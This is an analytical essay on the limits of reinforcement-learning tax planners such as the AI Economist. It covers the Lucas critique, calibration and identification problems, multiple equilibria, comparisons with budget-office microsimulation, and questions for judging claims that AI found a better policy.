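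Suppose a machine costs 100 coins and loses 15% of its value each year, and capital costs the firm 14% a year. Owning the machine for a year then costs 29 coins. A permanent tax credit of 10% lowers the price to 90 coins, so the yearly cost falls by 2.9 coins. Now suppose the credit lasts only one year at a time, with about five years in between. In a year with the credit, the firm pays 90 coins for a machine that will be worth 85 a year later, when the full price is back. Its cost for that year is 17.6 coins. In a year without the credit, the cost is 30.7 coins, slightly more than 29 because a new credit may soon lower the value of used machines. The difference of 13.1 coins is about 4.5 times the saving from a permanent credit, so firms have a much stronger reason to invest while the credit lasts. A model that treats every credit as permanent leaves out this extra incentive.

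Learning agents would probably find the trick of buying in the right year, since it raises their reward. But they learn only new decisions, and the researchers still supply everything those decisions depend on. In Gather-Trade-Build, that means the value of an extra coin, the labour cost of each action, the build-skills and the payout for a house.

Some of the simulation's inputs may have the wrong values. Others represent people's decisions, such as how much training to get and how much to pay for a house, which the researchers have fixed. The Lucas critique applies to these fixed decisions as much as to regression coefficients, because people may decide differently when policy changes.

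Lucas also argued that people's responses to a policy are predictable only if they understand the rule behind it. If a government makes a series of decisions with no announced pattern, people learn the pattern slowly, and perhaps only as extra noise. Lucas wrote that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens respond "must take the latter into their confidence". The AI Economist's agents have a million episodes in which to learn how the planner sets taxes. Real taxpayers facing a neural network that resets seven rates every year would have only a few years of experience and no rule they could read. A fixed, published schedule would be much closer to the case in which Lucas thought forecasts could work.

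Zheng and colleagues have a good defence, because anyone who predicts the response to an untried policy must assume something about tastes and technology. Lucas's calculation assumes that firms know how often the investment tax credit comes and goes, and that they can sell used machines at the market price. The Saez formula assumes that one person's choices do not affect another's income. The AI Economist assumes that tastes, skills and technology stay the same after a reform, rather than behaviour. For a large reform that is an improvement, provided the assumed numbers are roughly right. But the claim of immunity to the Lucas critique is too strong, because nobody estimated those numbers from how people respond to taxes.

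### Why matching the income distribution is not enough

The AI Economist's rough match to American incomes is a weak test, because very different economies can produce the same incomes under one tax.

Suppose a country has equal numbers of builders and gatherers, a flat tax of 50% and lump-sum redistribution. Builders earn 100 coins and gatherers earn 20. The planner's goal is to maximize the coins gatherers have at the end of the year. In the model, a person who would earn n coins without tax earns n × (1 − τ)^e at tax rate τ, where e is the elasticity. The table shows two settings that fit the observed incomes exactly.

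| | Economy A | Economy B |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | 0.25 | 1 |
| Incomes with no tax | 119 and 24 | 200 and 40 |
| Incomes under today's 50% tax | 100 and 20 | 100 and 20 |
| Gatherer's final coins under today's tax | 40 | 40 |
| Best flat tax | 70% | 25% |
| Gatherer's final coins at 70% | 42 | 29 |
| Gatherer's final coins at 25% | 33 | 45 |

A researcher who has data only on today's incomes, however much, cannot choose between A and B, and the wrong choice leaves the gatherers worse off than no reform. Data from a tax change would help, since a cut to 40% would raise incomes by about 5% in A and 20% in B.

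Economists call this the identification problem, which Rawat describes as whether we can use the data to distinguish the true model from other models that would produce the same data.

A researcher could use published elasticities to narrow the choice, adjusting the game until it matched both the incomes and the response. As a further check, the researcher could simulate a past reform not used in the adjustment and compare the result with what happened.

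A "calibrated" label is therefore weak evidence that a simulator's results apply to a real economy. *EconGym* (2025), a newer simulator with many kinds of economic task, includes a table that marks TaxAI as calibrated to real data and the AI Economist as uncalibrated. Yet later experiments with TaxAI produced implausible output figures even though it starts from realistic data.

### A failure to learn can look like a choice

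Simulated workers may cut their hours after a tax rise because working is no longer worth it or because training went wrong. *From Individual Learning to Market Equilibrium* (2025) describes a clear case of training going wrong, in a labour-market model where firms and unemployed workers search for each other. The model has only one competitive equilibrium, so the learned strategy can be checked against it. Standard reinforcement learning arrived at a markedly different strategy that made excess profits. One cause was that the learner's choices changed market-wide conditions, which no single firm in a competitive market could do. The other was that the costs and discounting used in training didn't match those in the economic model.

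The same kind of error could make the recommended tax rate badly wrong. Suppose raising the tax rate from 30% to 50% would make well-trained agents earn 5% less, but poorly trained ones earn 15% less. With the poorly trained agents, the measured elasticity would be 0.48 instead of 0.15. In the Saez example with G = 0.25 and a = 1.5, the best rate would then fall from 77% to 51%. Measuring exploitability can reveal this error, and so can comparing the agents with a simple strategy written by hand. If a rule such as "build whenever the payout exceeds the effort" earns more than the agents do, they have not finished learning.

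People can also make worse choices than simulated agents. Brookings' *Can AI model economic choices?* describes the simulated workers as "preternaturally rational" and notes that human players of the AI Economist's game often had lower utility than the agents, even with on-screen help. Running people and agents under identical rules would measure this difference. It matters most for complicated taxes, because a learned schedule whose rates go up and down is easier to misunderstand.

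### One tax, several possible outcomes

An economy can settle into more than one stable state under the same rules, as Curry's did without exports.

Suppose tax X leads to welfare of 100 or 60, depending on where the economy starts, and tax Y always leads to 85. A planner whose training began near the good state will choose X, and the reported results won't reveal the risk. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to list all the equilibria of a two-level problem. Rawat adds that researchers tend to select an equilibrium through the way they start training, without saying so, and that "convergence" in this literature means only that training has stopped changing the strategies.

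The remedy is to compare agents trained under the same tax from very different starting points. If the outcomes differ, a cautious government should judge each tax by its worst outcome. This could change the whole ranking of taxes in an economy with firms. The problem is probably less serious for a simple income tax, because each worker can always earn something alone.

### Who is missing from the simulation

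Researchers could test how much the small number of agents in Gather-Trade-Build matters by drawing 4, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents from the same range of skills and checking whether the learned tax rates stabilize as the number grows. The small number is already a concern because the planner's lead over the Saez tax was smaller with ten agents than with four.

The simulation also leaves out politics. Its planner can change any rate at the start of a year, and nobody can amend or repeal the decision. People who expect a repeal respond differently from people who expect a tax to last, as the machine example shows. Researchers could cancel the learned tax at random partway through some episodes and train the agents under that risk. They could also limit how far a rate may move in a year, which Trott and colleagues consider straightforward. The omission matters more for decisions with long-term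 effects, such as investing or retraining, than for whether to work an extra shift.

Agents in Gather-Trade-Build cannot hide income. If hiding a coin cost real builders 40% of its value, counting the risk of a fine, a marginal rate above 40% would raise no more money from them than a 40% rate. Researchers could add hiding as an action, with some chance of an audit, and see how far the learned rates fall. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier agent-based models of this kind, including one for designing audit programmes whose agents were calibrated from real-world experiments. The effect on the best tax is probably small for employees whose employers report their pay, but it could be large for business owners.

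Finally, agents cannot leave the simulated economy. In the earlier example with incomes of 30, 30, 100 and 300 coins, the builder pays about two-thirds of the revenue under the invented schedule. If the builder moved away, each gatherer would end the year with about 40 coins instead of 57, even before counting lost sales of wood and stone. An option to leave is easy to program, but deciding how attractive to make it is harder because it requires data on how many people moved after past tax changes. This matters much more for a city or a small country than for a large country.

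### What budget offices use

Finance ministries and budget offices already have tools for predicting the effects of a tax, and each has a different weakness.

| Tool | What goes into it | What analysts check it against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax microsimulation | Detailed tax law and a large sample of taxpayers | Other tax calculators and official projections | Few behavioural responses |
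| Estimated elasticities | Records from before and after tax changes | Estimates from other reforms | Large reforms and long-term effects |
| General equilibrium models | Equations for households, firms and markets | National statistics and official forecasts | Hard to fit, with limited variety among people |
| Learned planner | A simulated economy and an objective | Tax theory, in a very simple economy | Responses not estimated from data |

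Microsimulation is the main tool for analyzing income tax. The US Congressional Budget Office's model applies tax rules to a representative sample of filers for each year of the budget forecast (CBO, 2018). The Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, starts from 207,696 records from 2015 tax returns. The calculation is like running every household in the sample through tax software, once under current law and once under the proposed law.

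Analysts can check a model's tax calculations very precisely. OSPC, the group behind the open-source model Tax-Calculator, compares the model's results record by record with those of another calculator, TAXSIM. It also compares totals with the Congressional Budget Office's projections, and the two figures for total income before deductions differ by less than 1.5%. These checks catch mistakes in the tax rules, but they do not test whether the model predicts what people do after a reform, because they do not compare its results with observed outcomes.

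The models use estimates of behaviour from published research. According to Brookings, the Tax Policy Center's model assumes that reported incomes fall slightly as marginal rates rise, with larger responses from high earners. It also includes other responses, such as changes in when people sell assets. Brookings considers such models fairly accurate for changes close to current policy, but much harder to assess for dramatic ones. Models with the same purpose can also produce different results. The Congressional Research Service's *A Comparison of Two Open-Source Tax Microsimulation Models* attributes such differences to how analysts update old records, fill in missing data, choose a baseline and model behaviour.

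General equilibrium models let wages and prices respond, so they can include some of the indirect effects that made trade important in Gather-Trade-Build. But Gabriele and colleagues point out that versions with many different households must assume that each household keeps track of the entire distribution of wealth or income. This is unrealistic, and the computation it requires limits how varied the households can be.

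A learned planner can search for large reforms while everyone adapts, but it is weak on tax law and income data. Microsimulation handles both well, so analysts could combine the two. They could run a learned schedule through a microsimulation model to see how much revenue it raises and who gains or loses before anyone reacts, then add published elasticities to estimate the reactions. A schedule that looks good only with the simulated agents' responses would need much more evidence.

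Hinterlang and Taenzer (2024) tried a similar check for interest rates. According to Rawat, they trained a simulated central bank on a model fitted to US data from 1987 to 2007, then tested its rules in eleven other economic models. Inflation and output varied less than under standard rules of thumb. The eleven models could share a mistake, but this is still a much harder test than doing well in the simulator that produced the rules. Nobody seems to have tested a learned income tax this way.

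### Has any government used a learned planner?

As of December 2026, no government appears to have announced that it used a learned planner to set a tax. Salesforce hoped that officials would use the AI Economist to help design taxes, but in 2021 Trott and colleagues wrote that machine learning was not widely used in real policymaking. In *Reinforcement Learning for Economic Policy*, Tilbury (2022) wrote that even the older agent-based models had been adopted slowly.

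Governments use AI for related work. The newspaper Ведомости reported on 1 October 2026 that Russia's finance ministry plans to use AI models to forecast federal revenue (*Минфин планирует использовать ИИ для прогноза доходов госбюджета*). Forecasting what a tax system will collect is a different task from choosing the system. The state-run newspaper China Daily cites surveys by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that found more than 60% of member governments used AI for policy analysis, forecasting or designing public services. The categories are too broad to show whether any of these governments uses a learned planner.

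Central banks are closer to the research, since two of the MARL-BC researchers work at the Bank of Italy. They say their views do not necessarily reflect the bank's official position. A ministry could also be experimenting in private, since governments do not publish all their internal analysis.

### Rigged simulations and taxes nobody can explain

Anyone who wants a particular answer from a simulation can get it without falsifying data. A ministry that wanted low taxes could present economy B from the earlier table, one that wanted high taxes could present economy A, and both could truthfully say that their model matched the country's incomes. Officials could also choose an objective that favours the result they want, or train many planners and publish only the one they like.

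Bias can also be unintentional. Zheng and colleagues warn that a simulation may give bad advice if it underrepresents some communities or parts of the workforce. Karten and colleagues warn that someone could use their language-model economy to design policies that favour select groups, or to produce persuasive but misleading stories about the economy. They log every action their agents take so that outsiders can audit the system before any high-stakes use. The log would not show whether the researchers had tried and rejected other settings, so auditors would need a record of those too.

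A legislature also needs to be able to debate the reasons for a tax. Zheng and colleagues report that their learned taxes produced higher welfare than simpler ones but were harder to explain. Explaining the network afterwards is risky because, as Trott and colleagues caution, an explanation of a complex model can sound plausible and fail in new situations. A safer approach, like the one Koster and colleagues took in their resource game, is to use the planner only as a search tool and publish a simple rule. Citizens could then see the rule they live under, which also helps with Lucas's objection.

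Simon Chesterman, dean of law at the National University of Singapore, and Lofred Madzou of the World Economic Forum were the two outside experts who reviewed the AI Economist's risks. Neither raised additional ethical concerns, and both considered the research safe to publish. Getting their review was reasonable for a grid world that could not set a real tax, but it is not approval for using the method in government. A review for that purpose should include people the tax would affect and reviewers the developers did not choose.

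Zheng and colleagues also recommend that anyone who builds policy on an economic simulation should open the code to inspection and describe the ethical issues in a standard document. Openness will be harder as simulations become more realistic. PolicyEngine, which develops an open-source microsimulation model, explains that government models use confidential records that officials cannot share. Outsiders can use public survey data instead, but it understates income, especially at the top. Tax authorities could let independent auditors run the code on their premises and publish the findings.

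### Questions to ask when someone claims that AI found a better policy

A reader can usually answer the first five from the published study. The others often require new data or experiments.

1. **What does "better" mean?** Find the formula for welfare and check whose gains count for little or nothing. Then ask whether the policy still wins under a different reasonable formula.
2. **What did it beat?** The comparison should include doing nothing and the best simple rule that a search with similar computing time can find, using the same policy tools.
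3. **How many training runs were there, and did the researchers leave any out?** Episodes from one trained network do not count as separate runs.
4. **Had the agents finished learning under every policy?** Look for measured exploitability, or at least for agents that trained from different starting points and behaved alike.
5. **Does the simulated economy look normal under today's policy?** Check income per person, hours worked and inequality before considering any improvement.
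6. **Do the simulated people respond to a past reform as real people did?** The reform should be one that the researchers did not use to adjust the model.
7. **Does another set of parameters fit the data equally well?** If so, the policy should also do well with those parameters.
8. **What can real people do that the agents cannot?** Ask about retraining, hiding income, moving away and expecting a repeal, and whether adding any of these changes the recommendation.
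9. **Does the policy win in a model that somebody else built?** Varying two numbers in the original simulator, as in the Covid-19 study, is a much weaker test.
10. **Who loses, and how much?** A microsimulation model with real tax records can answer this before anyone decides whether to trust the simulated behaviour.
11. **Could a legislature write the policy into law and explain it?** If only a neural network can apply it, ask how much welfare a readable version would give up.
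12. **Who can rerun the work, and who will answer for the result?** There should be a named official who is responsible for the policy, and auditors who do not depend on the people who built the simulation.
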